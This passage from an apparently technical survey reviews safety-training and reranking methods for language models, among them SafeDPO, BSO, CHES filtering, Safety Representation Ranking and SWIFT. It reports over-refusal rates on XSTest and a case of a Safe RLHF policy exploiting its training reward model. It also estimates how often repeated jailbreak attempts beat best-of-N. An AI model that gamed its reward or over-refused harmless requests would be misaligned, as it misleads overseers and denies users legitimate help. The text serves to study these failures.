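| Three epochs, initial sampling included, with cache | 25.0 | 8.7 | 2.9 |

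Compute is again measured in multiples of one epoch of supervised fine-tuning. The saving now depends mainly on the number of epochs, since online DPO samples again every epoch and the full method samples only once. Building pairs from fewer initial samples would save more compute, but would leave fewer samples to choose from using the hybrid reward.

Measured times are a useful check on operation counts, which don't give the running time because generating one token at a time uses graphics processors inefficiently. If sampling takes a share *s* of the training time, removing it can make training at most 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast.

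| Source | Training measured | Share of time spent sampling | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) | Qwen3-32B with GRPO, ordinary answer lengths | 49% | 2.0 |
| *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* | The same, with long reasoning | 58% | 2.4 |
| *RLHFSpec* (2025) | Standard RLHF with four models | more than 68.4% | more than 3.2 |
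| *History Rhymes* (2025) | A code model, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | 6.3 |
| *History Rhymes* | A mathematics model, answers of up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | 11 |

*History Rhymes* also reports that sampling takes up more than 95% of the time when answers can run to 32,000 tokens or more, which would allow a speed-up of more than 20 times. A 300-fold speed-up would require sampling to take up 99.7% of the time. These systems use reinforcement learning instead of online DPO, so the figures are only a rough guide. But the answers in Deng and colleagues' experiments have at most 384 tokens, which makes the highest shares unlikely. Lee and colleagues found a speed-up in a similar range: their method, which also samples only once, was seven times as fast as online training.

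A twofold to sevenfold saving would still matter to a developer with a small budget. The hybrid reward also avoids the memory use of a separate reward model.

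## Re-ordering and filtering preference pairs without a reward model

PKU-SafeRLHF includes a ranking of the answers in each pair and a safe or unsafe label for every answer. A developer can therefore re-order its pairs by a fixed rule, without computing a score for each answer as Deng and colleagues do.

### SafeDPO's rule for each pair

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents such a rule. Safe RLHF limits only a policy's average cost, but SafeDPO is meant to produce a policy that never gives an unsafe answer. In theory, it keeps the helpfulness reward of every safe answer and sets the reward of every unsafe one to minus infinity. The factor exp(*r*/β) in the formula for the ideal policy is then zero for every unsafe answer, so all the probability is on safe answers.

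SafeDPO doesn't need to compute that reward, because DPO needs only the order the reward would give the two answers in each pair. A safe answer ranks above an unsafe one, and two safe answers keep the order annotators gave them for helpfulness. Two unsafe answers should both end up with zero probability, so SafeDPO ignores their order.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | What SafeDPO does | Margin |
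|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the pair | None |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the pair | Δ |
| Unsafe | Safe | Reverses the pair | Δ |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair | None |

The margin Δ enters the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u - m\Delta)\big]$$

As before, *u* is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The switch *m* is 1 for a mixed pair (one safe answer and one unsafe) and 0 for two safe answers. The main experiments use β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. A mixed pair then starts with a gradient weight of almost 1 instead of 0.5, and the weight doesn't fall to 0.5 until the log ratio of the safe answer's probability to the unsafe one's has risen by 100. If both answers have 100 tokens, every token of the safe answer would have to become 65% more likely and every token of the unsafe one 39% less likely. Many tokens in a fluent answer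 are already too likely to rise that much, so most of the change must come from suppressing the unsafe answer.

Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the best possible policy. The safe answer wins every mixed pair, so the ideal gap is infinite with or without a margin. But the margin does affect a training run of limited length. At Δ = 50 the policy became less helpful, which they attribute to a near-constant push against unsafe answers, a pressure known to make models degenerate.

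Discarding pairs also means that the policy learns nothing from prompts that have only unsafe answers. Kumar and colleagues found even the safer answer unsafe in most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, so with their labels the rule would discard most of the dataset.

### SafeDPO compared with Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca, an instruction-following model built on Llama, on about 27,000 preference pairs. A trained cost model rated 97.2% of the resulting model's answers harmless. Across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the figure was between 95.5% and 97.9%. For each of 100 test questions, five people also labelled two answers from each method, and GPT-5.1 judged answers to XSTest.

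| Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to people | 43.0% | 93.2% | 94.3% |
| Helpful, according to people | 86.8% | 49.7% | 49.9% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused, fully or partly | not reported | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Harmful XSTest prompts answered safely | not reported | 84.5% | 100% |

Human annotators rated SafeDPO and Safe RLHF practically equal, which is a good result for SafeDPO because it needs no reward model, cost model or sampling. The instructions told annotators to disregard safety, so a working answer to a harmful request counted as helpful, which partly explains the low helpfulness figures. The methods differ more on XSTest, where a developer could reasonably prefer either. SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts and Safe RLHF refused only 8, but Safe RLHF gave unsafe answers to 31 of the 200 harmful prompts and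 SafeDPO gave none.

The comparison also provides some of the clearest evidence that a policy can exploit safety rewards. Kim and colleagues scored the models with a reward model and a cost model nearly identical to the ones used to train Safe RLHF. On a scale from 0 to 10, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. That lead disappeared with other scorers, and the human annotators saw no difference.

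Further experiments help separate the effects of the rule and the margin. The next table compares four policies, all trained with Δ = 10. Helpfulness is scaled so that supervised fine-tuning scores 0 and ordinary DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10.

| Training pairs | Harmless answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by helpfulness | 51.6% | 9.2 |
| Ordered by helpfulness, only those with a safe winner | 62.1% | 8.8 |
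| Ordered by safety | 93.9% | 3.4 |
| SafeDPO's rule | 97.2% | 4.9 |

SafeDPO differs from the second policy only in including the reversed pairs, which account for 35 points of safety. These pairs include the cases where the unsafe answer was more helpful, so the policy probably learns from them to give up helpfulness for safety. Kim and colleagues stress that a margin alone isn't enough, but adding one greatly increased the share of harmless answers from the policy trained on safety labels, which was only 76.8% without it. The rule's advantage over that policy is mostly in helpfulness.

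### BSO and the ratio between two answers

Nguyen and colleagues derive SafeDPO's loss from a finite penalty. In their BSO framework (Bregman Safety Optimization), an unsafe answer loses *C* points of reward. If *s* is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} e^{C(s_l - s_w)/\beta}$$

Here ρ(*y*) is an answer's probability under the ideal policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and *p* is the probability that people find *y_w* more helpful than *y_l*. Suppose β = 1, *p* = 0.8 and *C* = 3. If both answers are safe, the ratio of *y_w*'s probability to *y_l*'s should be four times what it is under the reference policy. If only *y_w* is unsafe, the penalty multiplies that factor of four by about 0.05, so the ratio should be about a fifth of what it is under the reference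 policy.

Training then means matching the policy's ratio to the ratio implied by the data, which is called density ratio matching. BSO measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent line. Each convex function gives a different loss, and the logistic one gives SafeDPO's loss with *C* in place of Δ. The margin, which SafeDPO introduced without deriving, is therefore a penalty on unsafe answers.

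That derivation assumes pairs ordered by helpfulness. A very large *C* makes the loss numerically unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues keep *C* moderate and reverse and delete pairs as SafeDPO does. Once the safe answer is preferred in every pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, *C* no longer sets the target ratio and affects only how strongly each pair influences training.

With the main settings, their preferred loss gives a mixed pair about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the initial weight of a pair of equally safe answers. The training code caps the size of each update, but in any batch with a mixed pair, the other pairs still have almost no influence. This may be why the method is so sensitive to its settings. Performance declined once *C* reached 40, and it collapsed when the parameter that amplifies mixed pairs rose from 0.2 to 0.6.

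In the BSO paper's charts, BSO scores higher than SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on both safety and helpfulness, for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. The advantage was smaller on Llama, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the safety gain over SafeDPO on Qwen as slight. They chose *C* separately for Qwen by comparing eight values, so part of the lead may come from tuning. The runs took only about 20 and 45 minutes on a single H200 GPU, so a developer could easily try both losses.

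### When training to refuse reduces refusals

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. This is harmless if the probability moves to answers with the same meaning, but the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning.

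The cause is easiest to see with one-word answers. The output layer of a language model stores a vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the current hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels what they have in common. Suppose the chosen answer is "No", the rejected one is "Never", and the vectors have two dimensions. The direction is then (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1), and one step of that size has these effects:

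| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76% |

The loss has fallen because "No" went from 8.5 times as likely as "Never" to about 63 times as likely, but the model now mostly outputs "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models, even when they trained on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 40 percentage points. By step 25, other spellings of "no" had gained the most, so the reversal of meaning was temporary in this small experiment.

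Their experiment on safety training is more worrying, because the training made models refuse harmful prompts less often. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to sample two answers to each of several hundred harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench. Both models already refused most of these prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above other answers and used a general reward model to break ties. After one epoch of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts. The training was meant only to teach refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop.

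In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", subtracting one answer from the other removes much of what makes them both refusals. Training separately on pairs of two compliant answers did similar damage. The drop may have been so large partly because the researchers used a high learning rate, the largest of five values that still lowered the loss.

### Filtering pairs by their hidden states

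For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k \mathbf{h}^{+}_k,\; \sum_k \mathbf{h}^{-}_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k \mathbf{h}^{+}_k \Big\|^2$$

Here **h**⁺_k is the final hidden state from which the model predicts token *k* of the chosen answer, **h**⁻_k is the same for the rejected answer, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. A higher score predicts more displacement. Long rejected answers tend to raise the score, so for safety data the researchers replace each sum with an average over the answer's tokens. If the chosen answer is a refusal with average state (3, 1), pairing it with a rejected refusal at (3, 2) gives a score of 11 − 10 = 1, while pairing it with a rejected compliant answer at (1, 2) gives 5 − 10 = −5, so the second pair is safer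 to train on.

CHES needs one pass of the model over the data and no safety labels. It uses hidden states to test whether two answers differ enough to learn from, whereas Deng and colleagues' reward uses them to identify the safer answer. When the CHES researchers trained models on sets of 512 general-purpose pairs, sets with higher CHES scores always produced more displacement. Comparing only the last hidden states of the two answers did not predict displacement, even though last-token states worked best for Deng and colleagues' safety score.

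The researchers then trained on only the 5% of the SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest scores. They compared this with adding a supervised loss that directly rewards the chosen answer, and with training on SORRY-Bench's own human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer. The middle columns show changes in the natural logarithm of the chosen answer's probability.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
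|---|---|---|---|
| All sampled pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| All sampled pairs plus supervised loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| 5% with the lowest CHES scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Larger rise than with the supervised loss |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |

Razin and colleagues show the refusal rates after filtering in a chart but don't give the numbers. Filtering reversed the effect on refusals, but the chosen answers still became much less likely. It evidently redirected displacement more than it stopped it, so that other refusals became more likely. Log-probabilities are therefore a poor guide to whether displacement has done harm.

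The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, and keeping more brought the drop back. Training on so few randomly chosen pairs would also limit the damage, but the small number wouldn't explain why refusals rose. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers also had higher CHES scores than most mixed pairs, so a developer with a reliable refusal classifier could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only mixed pairs.

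SafeDPO discards pairs of unsafe answers but keeps pairs of safe ones, including pairs of refusals. Its high safety scores suggest that this did little harm on PKU-SafeRLHF, perhaps because the margin gives mixed pairs much more weight. Deng and colleagues' preference confidence also helps prevent displacement, because two refusals with equal rewards barely affect the policy. But with a large α, even a small reward gap produces high confidence, so two refusals that differ slightly in tone could still cause displacement.

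Other papers change the loss instead of the data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, find that models understand the two answers in a pair unequally well, and adjust how strongly training acts on each. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* replaces DPO's single comparison with two goals. One is to train the model to refuse even when part of a harmful answer is already written, and the other is to make it unlearn harmful knowledge.

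### Does DPO only re-order answers?

These results are consistent with one part of Deng and colleagues' hypothesis that preference training mostly re-orders the answers a policy already gives. Llama complied with about a quarter of the SORRY-Bench prompts before training, so it could already produce the kind of harmful answers that became common afterwards. Training made this existing behaviour more probable, as the hypothesis predicts.

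But the new order differed from the one the labels specified. Compliance rose from 25.6% to 66.6% of answers, even though no pair ranked compliance above refusal. The ideal policy in the formula for π\* can't behave this way if the reward favours refusals, but DPO controls only the ratio within each pair. A developer who uses the formula to predict the result of re-ranking assumes that the pairs constrain the policy far more than they do.

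The trained Llama would also almost never repeat the exact refusals it had sampled, because a fall of 48.1 in log-probability makes a text about 10²¹ times less likely. Any exact text of that length is unlikely, and the model could have switched to paraphrases without changing its behaviour. But its refusal rate also fell, so paraphrase can't be the full explanation.

The choice between refusing and complying often happens in the first few words. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) modified DPO to focus on the opening tokens of the PKU-SafeRLHF answers. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained this way gave safe answers on AdvBench 82.1% of the time, compared with 45.2% for ordinary DPO. The gain suggests that re-ordering complete answers is an inefficient way to change that early choice.

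### When on-policy pairs help

Razin and colleagues saw failures when training on freshly sampled, on-policy pairs, but not when training on human-labelled pairs, which came from a variety of models. The comparison is imperfect because training on the human-labelled pairs used a learning rate five times lower, but it is still evidence against a general rule that on-policy data are better. By contrast, Deng and colleagues lowered the unsafe rate under three different losses by rebuilding their pairs from the policy's own answers.

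In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-Based LM*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy data directly, though for general quality rather than safety. They trained three models for two rounds, using either the model's own answers (on-policy) or answers from a public dataset (off-policy). One reward model labelled both kinds by the same standard. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

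| Data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round, off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| One round, on-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

On-policy data gave Llama about three times the improvement of off-policy data in the first round. For Zephyr, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, on-policy data initially gave less than half the improvement of off-policy data, but it worked much better than off-policy data after a round of off-policy training had improved the model. Phi-2 got slightly worse with on-policy data, though its changes were small.

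Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model first needs diverse answers that show it what people prefer, including kinds of answer it rarely writes itself. Later it needs high-quality answers similar to those it already writes, which its own samples provide. They estimate which stage a model is in by checking whether the dataset or the model's own output better approximates the text that the preferences favour, so the stages are more than labels for whichever data worked.

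In safety training, the stage can differ from prompt to prompt. If each answer to a prompt is independently unsafe with probability *p*, two samples will include one safe and one unsafe answer with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% when *p* is 0.5 but only 9.5% when *p* is 0.05 or 0.95. On-policy data are therefore most useful for prompts that the policy sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. If it almost always complies, as Deng and colleagues' toxic policy often did, the safe answers have to come from another source. If it almost always refuses, two samples will usually both be refusals, the kind of pair that made Llama less safe. When *p* is 0.05 or 0.95, taking eight samples instead of two raises the chance of getting both kinds of answer from 9.5% to 34%. If all eight are refusals, leaving the prompt out is probably better than ranking them.

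## Safety Representation Ranking: choosing the safest answer at generation time

Deng and colleagues re-ranked answers to produce training data. A developer can instead re-rank answers each time a user sends a request, and leave the model unchanged. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* (Du, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such method, Safety Representation Ranking (SRR). SRR is a form of best-of-N in which a small ranker uses the model's hidden states to score the candidate answers. Unlike Deng and colleagues' hybrid reward, the ranker processes all the candidates together.

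### How the ranker scores a list

The ranker takes the last token's hidden state for the request and for each candidate answer. These states come from about a quarter of the way up the model, which is layer 8 of 32 in Mistral-7B. Du and colleagues avoid the final layers because those specialise in predicting the next token.

A linear projection then shortens each vector, which keeps the ranker small. *Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a nearly identical ranker to choose among answers to mathematics and coding problems. That ranker had 0.3 million parameters with the projection and 192 million without it, and the two versions were equally accurate on mathematics.

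The shortened vectors go into a one-layer transformer together. Its attention mechanism lets each vector take in information from the others, so a candidate's output vector **o**_i depends on the request and on the rival candidates. The candidate's score is the cosine of the angle between its output vector and the request's, **o**_0:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbf{o}_0 \cdot \mathbf{o}_i}{\|\mathbf{o}_0\|\,\|\mathbf{o}_i\|}$$

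Scores lie between −1 and 1. A softmax with temperature τ turns them into probabilities, and training minimises the KL divergence between these and a target *p*\*, which is divided equally among the safe candidates and is zero for the unsafe ones:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i p^*_i \log \frac{p^*_i}{\hat p_i}$$

The language model stays frozen, and only the ranker's parameters, fewer than 5 million, change.

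Suppose a user asks for a fake identity card and the model writes three answers: a refusal, a warning that explains how to replace a lost card, and forging instructions. The request's output vector is (1, 0) and τ is 0.2.

| Candidate | Output vector | Score | exp(*s*/τ) | Probability | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 54.6 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Warning | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
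| Instructions | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 20.1 | 0.27 | 0 |

SRR would return the refusal, which is safe, but the loss is still high, about 1.63, because the warning ranks below the instructions. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is (*p̂_i* − *p*\*_i)/τ, so the next update raises the warning's score and lowers the other two, including the refusal's. Training therefore favors ranking every safe answer above every unsafe one, not just ranking a safe answer first.

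The target also gives a bare refusal and a useful warning the same value, so nothing in SRR favours the more helpful safe answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* addresses this by deriving a score from Safe RLHF's constrained objective. Developers can use this score in best-of-N without designing a new search method.

### Accuracy on pairs of answers

Du and colleagues tested SRR on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They trained a ranker on 50 prompts from each of three benchmarks and tested it on the remaining prompts. To get harmful and safe answers, they sampled each prompt 20 times after examples of a model complying with harmful requests and 20 times after examples of a model refusing them. Given a pair with one safe and one harmful answer, the ranker had to score the safe one higher. The figures below are averages over the three models.

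| Scorer | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRR trained on HarmBench | 88.1% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| SRR trained on SORRY-Bench | 82.2% | 87.9% | 81.0% |
| SRR trained on JailbreakBench | 86.4% | 79.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-2 reward model | 44.7% | 54.9% | 62.5% |

The ranker's accuracy fell by 2 to 11 points on a new benchmark. That is good transfer from 50 training prompts, but only the prompts were new. Du and colleagues produced and labelled the answers in the same way for all three benchmarks, so the test doesn't measure how well the ranker handles a different style of harmful answer.

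Some of the test sets were also small. Qwen's HarmBench percentages all match whole numbers of pairs out of 34, while Mistral's match 142 and Vicuna's 125. Qwen probably gave both a clearly safe and a clearly harmful answer to few prompts. If Qwen's test set had 34 pairs, its 82.4% would be 28 correct pairs, and the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 65% and 92%.

### A weak baseline and keyword labels

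The gap between 88% and 45% on HarmBench is due more to the weak baseline than to SRR. GPT-2 is a language model from 2019, and the version that Du and colleagues used as a reward model did worse than guessing on HarmBench, ordering only 35.2% of pairs correctly for Mistral. Beating it doesn't show that hidden states are a better source than text for judging safety.

*Language Ranker* includes a fairer comparison, but on mathematics rather than safety. Zhang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten answers to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy was 25.1% using the first answer, 42.9% when a GPT-2 reward model trained for the task chose the answer, 45.1% with a reward model fine-tuned from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and 46.3% with the hidden-state ranker. A small ranker can therefore match a full-sized reward model on problems with checkable answers.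 On safety, the closest comparison is Deng and colleagues' test, in which a trained 7-billion-parameter reward model chose safe answers more often than the hybrid reward did.

Using pairs also leaves the main idea of SRR largely untested. With one safe and one unsafe candidate, the target is 1 and 0, and the loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\Big(\frac{s_{\text{safe}} - s_{\text{unsafe}}}{\tau}\Big)$$

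This is the standard Bradley-Terry loss for reward models with a scaling factor. Both training and evaluation used only pairs, so these accuracy figures don't measure how well the method ranks longer lists. Results on mathematics suggest that processing the candidates together makes little difference. When Zhang and colleagues scored each of the ten answers separately, accuracy fell only from 46.3% to 45.8% for Llama and rose from 74.8% to 75.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

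A longer list is also harder to rank. Suppose a ranker places a safe answer above any one unsafe answer 88% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would place that answer above nine unsafe ones only 32% of the time. Real errors tend to occur together, so the true figure would be higher, but 88% accuracy on pairs doesn't mean that 88% of users would get a safe answer.

The labels are the most serious weakness. Du and colleagues marked an answer as safe if it contained words such as "Sorry", "unable", "illegal" or "understand", and as harmful if it contained "sure" or "certainly". They discarded answers that failed this check. "Sure, but first you should know why this is dangerous" could count as harmful, while an answer that began "I understand" and then gave instructions could count as safe. A program that searched for the same words would score almost perfectly on this test. The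 88% therefore measures agreement with a word list and doesn't show whether such rankers detect harm or the wording of refusals.

Most safe answers were probably generated after examples of refusal, and most harmful ones after examples of compliance. If those examples were still in the prompt when the ranker read the hidden states, it could have learned another shortcut, which is to recognise the examples instead of the answers.

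In two further tests, SRR ranked 94.3% of pairs correctly on Harmcopy, which Du and colleagues use to test for privacy infringement, but only 52.5% on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social bias. The BBQ result is close to chance. A ranker that relied on words like "Sure" and "Sorry" would probably do poorly on BBQ, because biased answers don't usually begin with "Sure", nor unbiased ones with "Sorry". Bias might also be harder to read from a single hidden state. Scores from within a model can still help with bias, however. In *Reward Yourself*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) report improvements of more than 20% on bias tasks when they combined a model's own reward signal with existing reward models.

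### Smaller gains on real outputs

Du and colleagues also tested SRR during generation under jailbreak attacks, comparing the answer it selected with the model's most likely answer. Each cell shows the share of safe answers before and after ranking.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82.5% → 83.2% | 54.4% → 63.3% | 68.5% → 73.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 16.3% → 38.8% | 32.9% → 39.2% | 24.6% → 39.0% |
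| SORRY-Bench | 84.3% → 86.2% | 46.2% → 67.2% | 65.3% → 76.7% |

These results are the most useful ones for a developer, but they are uneven. Qwen's HarmBench figures correspond to a gain of one safe answer, from 118 to 119 out of 143. Its gain on JailbreakBench, from 13 safe answers to 31 out of 80, is far too large to be chance, as is Mistral's on SORRY-Bench. However, 49 of Qwen's 80 JailbreakBench answers were unsafe after ranking.

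A ranker with high accuracy on pairs can bring such small gains because it only helps when a list contains both safe and unsafe answers. Suppose that of 100 prompts, 30 produce only safe answers, 40 only unsafe ones, and 30 an even mixture. Without ranking, about 45 prompts get a safe answer. A ranker that chooses correctly for 88% of the mixed lists raises this to about 56, and a perfect one to 60. Du and colleagues don't report how many of their lists contained at least one safe answer, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining failures were the ranker's mistakes.

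When SRR chose among ten of Qwen's answers to each MATH problem, accuracy was between 68.5% and 69.1%, compared with 68.7% without it, so the safety score is roughly unrelated to whether a solution is correct. The result is weak evidence about over-refusal, because a model almost never refuses a mathematics problem and the ranker had no refusals to choose. XSTest's harmless but alarming prompts would be a better test. A model might answer such a prompt seven times and refuse once, and a ranker that had learned to score "Sorry" highly would then pick the refusal.

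Du and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible, but they count only the scoring. The model must also generate every candidate, so with ten candidates, every request takes about ten times as much generation. The user also can't start reading until all the candidates are complete.

### When every candidate is unsafe

A ranker can return a safe answer only if the list contains one. If each answer to a prompt is independently unsafe with probability *p*, all *N* are unsafe with probability *p^N*.

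| Chance that one answer is unsafe | Chance that all 8 are unsafe | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 5 |
| 90% | 43% | 29 |
| 99% | 92% | 299 |

Best-of-N works well for prompts that the model already handles safely about half the time. A successful jailbreak moves a prompt towards the bottom row, so best-of-N protects less against stronger attacks. If 70% of the answers to a prompt are unsafe, eight samples and a perfect ranker reduce the risk to 6% per attempt, but an attacker who tries 20 times would still have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

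SRR also can't detect when a list has no safe answer. The probabilities for each list always add up to 1, and every training list contained a safe candidate, so the ranker never learned a score below which it should return nothing. A developer could guarantee a safe candidate by adding a stock refusal to every list, but the ranker might then choose that refusal for harmless requests too. Checking the top-ranked answer with a guard model would avoid this problem, but it would bring back the separate judge that SRR was meant to replace.

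*Certifiable Safe RLHF* states that, as *N* grows, best-of-N finds the best response if the model's answers include it and the scores are accurate. The method first trains the policy for safety, then picks the one of ten answers with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any cost above the threshold. More than 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

Reasoning models provide some evidence that trained models often have a safe answer among those they might generate. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied models that had learned to reason about safety by imitating larger models. They sampled eight answers to each prompt on which a model had failed. For a significant fraction of these prompts, more than half of the answers were safe.

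One ranker needs no safety labels. It runs each answer through the safety-trained model and the same model before safety training, then compares the two hidden states of the last token. Unsafe answers tend to have more similar states, which suggests that these answers are left over from the original model. The ranker therefore returns the answer with the lowest similarity. Across 42 combinations of models, this reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. Choosing the answer that the model was most confident in made attacks 46% to 87% more successful.

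The method lowered scores by 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on part of MMLU, perhaps because an answer can differ from the original model's simply by being worse. SRR avoided such a drop on mathematics. The method also needs a second model in memory, although a developer could run the method only on requests that look risky.

Another option is to intervene before the answers are complete. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) trains a critic on a model's sampled answers and uses it to guide a search among partial ones. Unlike a ranker for complete answers, this search can drop an answer after its first harmful sentence and continue from a safer beginning, so it can reach safe answers that eight ordinary samples would probably miss.

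### SWIFT: a reward from every token

SRR reads only the last token of each answer, which may be a poor choice because *Bleeding Pathways Vanishing Discriminability in LLM Hidden States Fuels Jailbreak Attacks* reports that the hidden states of safe and harmful answers become harder to separate as generation proceeds. SWIFT (Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique) reads every token instead. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* to choose among a model's answers without a large reward model.

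For each token *t*, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. One linear function of this vector gives a reward *r_t*, and another, passed through the logistic function, gives a gate *g_t* between 0 and 1. The answer's score is the average reward weighted by the gates:

$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

If three tokens have rewards of 0, 4 and −2 and gates of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 3.4/1.1, or about 3.1, compared with 0.67 for a plain average. The gates let a few informative tokens outweigh a long stretch of routine text, which would help when scoring an answer that hides one dangerous detail among harmless paragraphs. On MATH, removing the gates lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 54.8%.

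For Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, less than 0.005% as many as the reward models Guo and colleagues compared it with. They trained it on 6,000 questions from each dataset, with eight answers per question marked correct or incorrect. Using SWIFT to choose among 64 Llama-3.1-8B answers to each MATH problem gave 62.6% accuracy, compared with 53.4% for the best large reward model and 47.2% for a single answer.

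Part of SWIFT's lead comes from training on the same dataset and the same model's answers as the test. To account for this, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned one competitor, the 7-billion-parameter EurusRM, on SWIFT's training data. SWIFT then led by only 0.6 points on GSM8K (89.0% against 88.4%), but still by 6.4 points on MATH and 8.0 on code comprehension. The fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so a fully retrained reward model might have done better.

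None of SWIFT's six test datasets concerns safety. Three contain mathematics problems, and the others test code comprehension, common sense and tracking whether a coin is heads up. Related work by Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, also used no safety datasets. They found that a probe using less than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state could predict whether a model would solve a problem.

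A developer could train SWIFT on safe and unsafe answers without changing its design, but its results on mathematics may not carry over to safety. Guo and colleagues could check each solution against a known answer, so their labels were nearly free of errors. Safety labels have to come from people or guard models, and SWIFT would learn their mistakes too. SWIFT also gives high weight to words such as "answer" and to the symbols that mark the final result, and in a safety dataset it could easily give that weight to "Sorry" and "Sure" instead.

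## LEGEND: using a safety direction to improve a standard reward model

SRR and SWIFT replace the reward model with a small readout, so they need the language model's hidden states for every answer they score. *LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden states only once, to annotate the training data for a standard reward model. It gives each preference pair a number that estimates how much safer the chosen answer is than the rejected one. After training, the reward model needs only the text to score an answer.

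### Margins in the reward-model loss

A preference pair records which answer is safer but not by how much. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on that model family, annotators also rated the size of each difference on four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta's safety reward model correctly ordered 94.3% of the pairs at the top level but only 55.3% at the bottom level.

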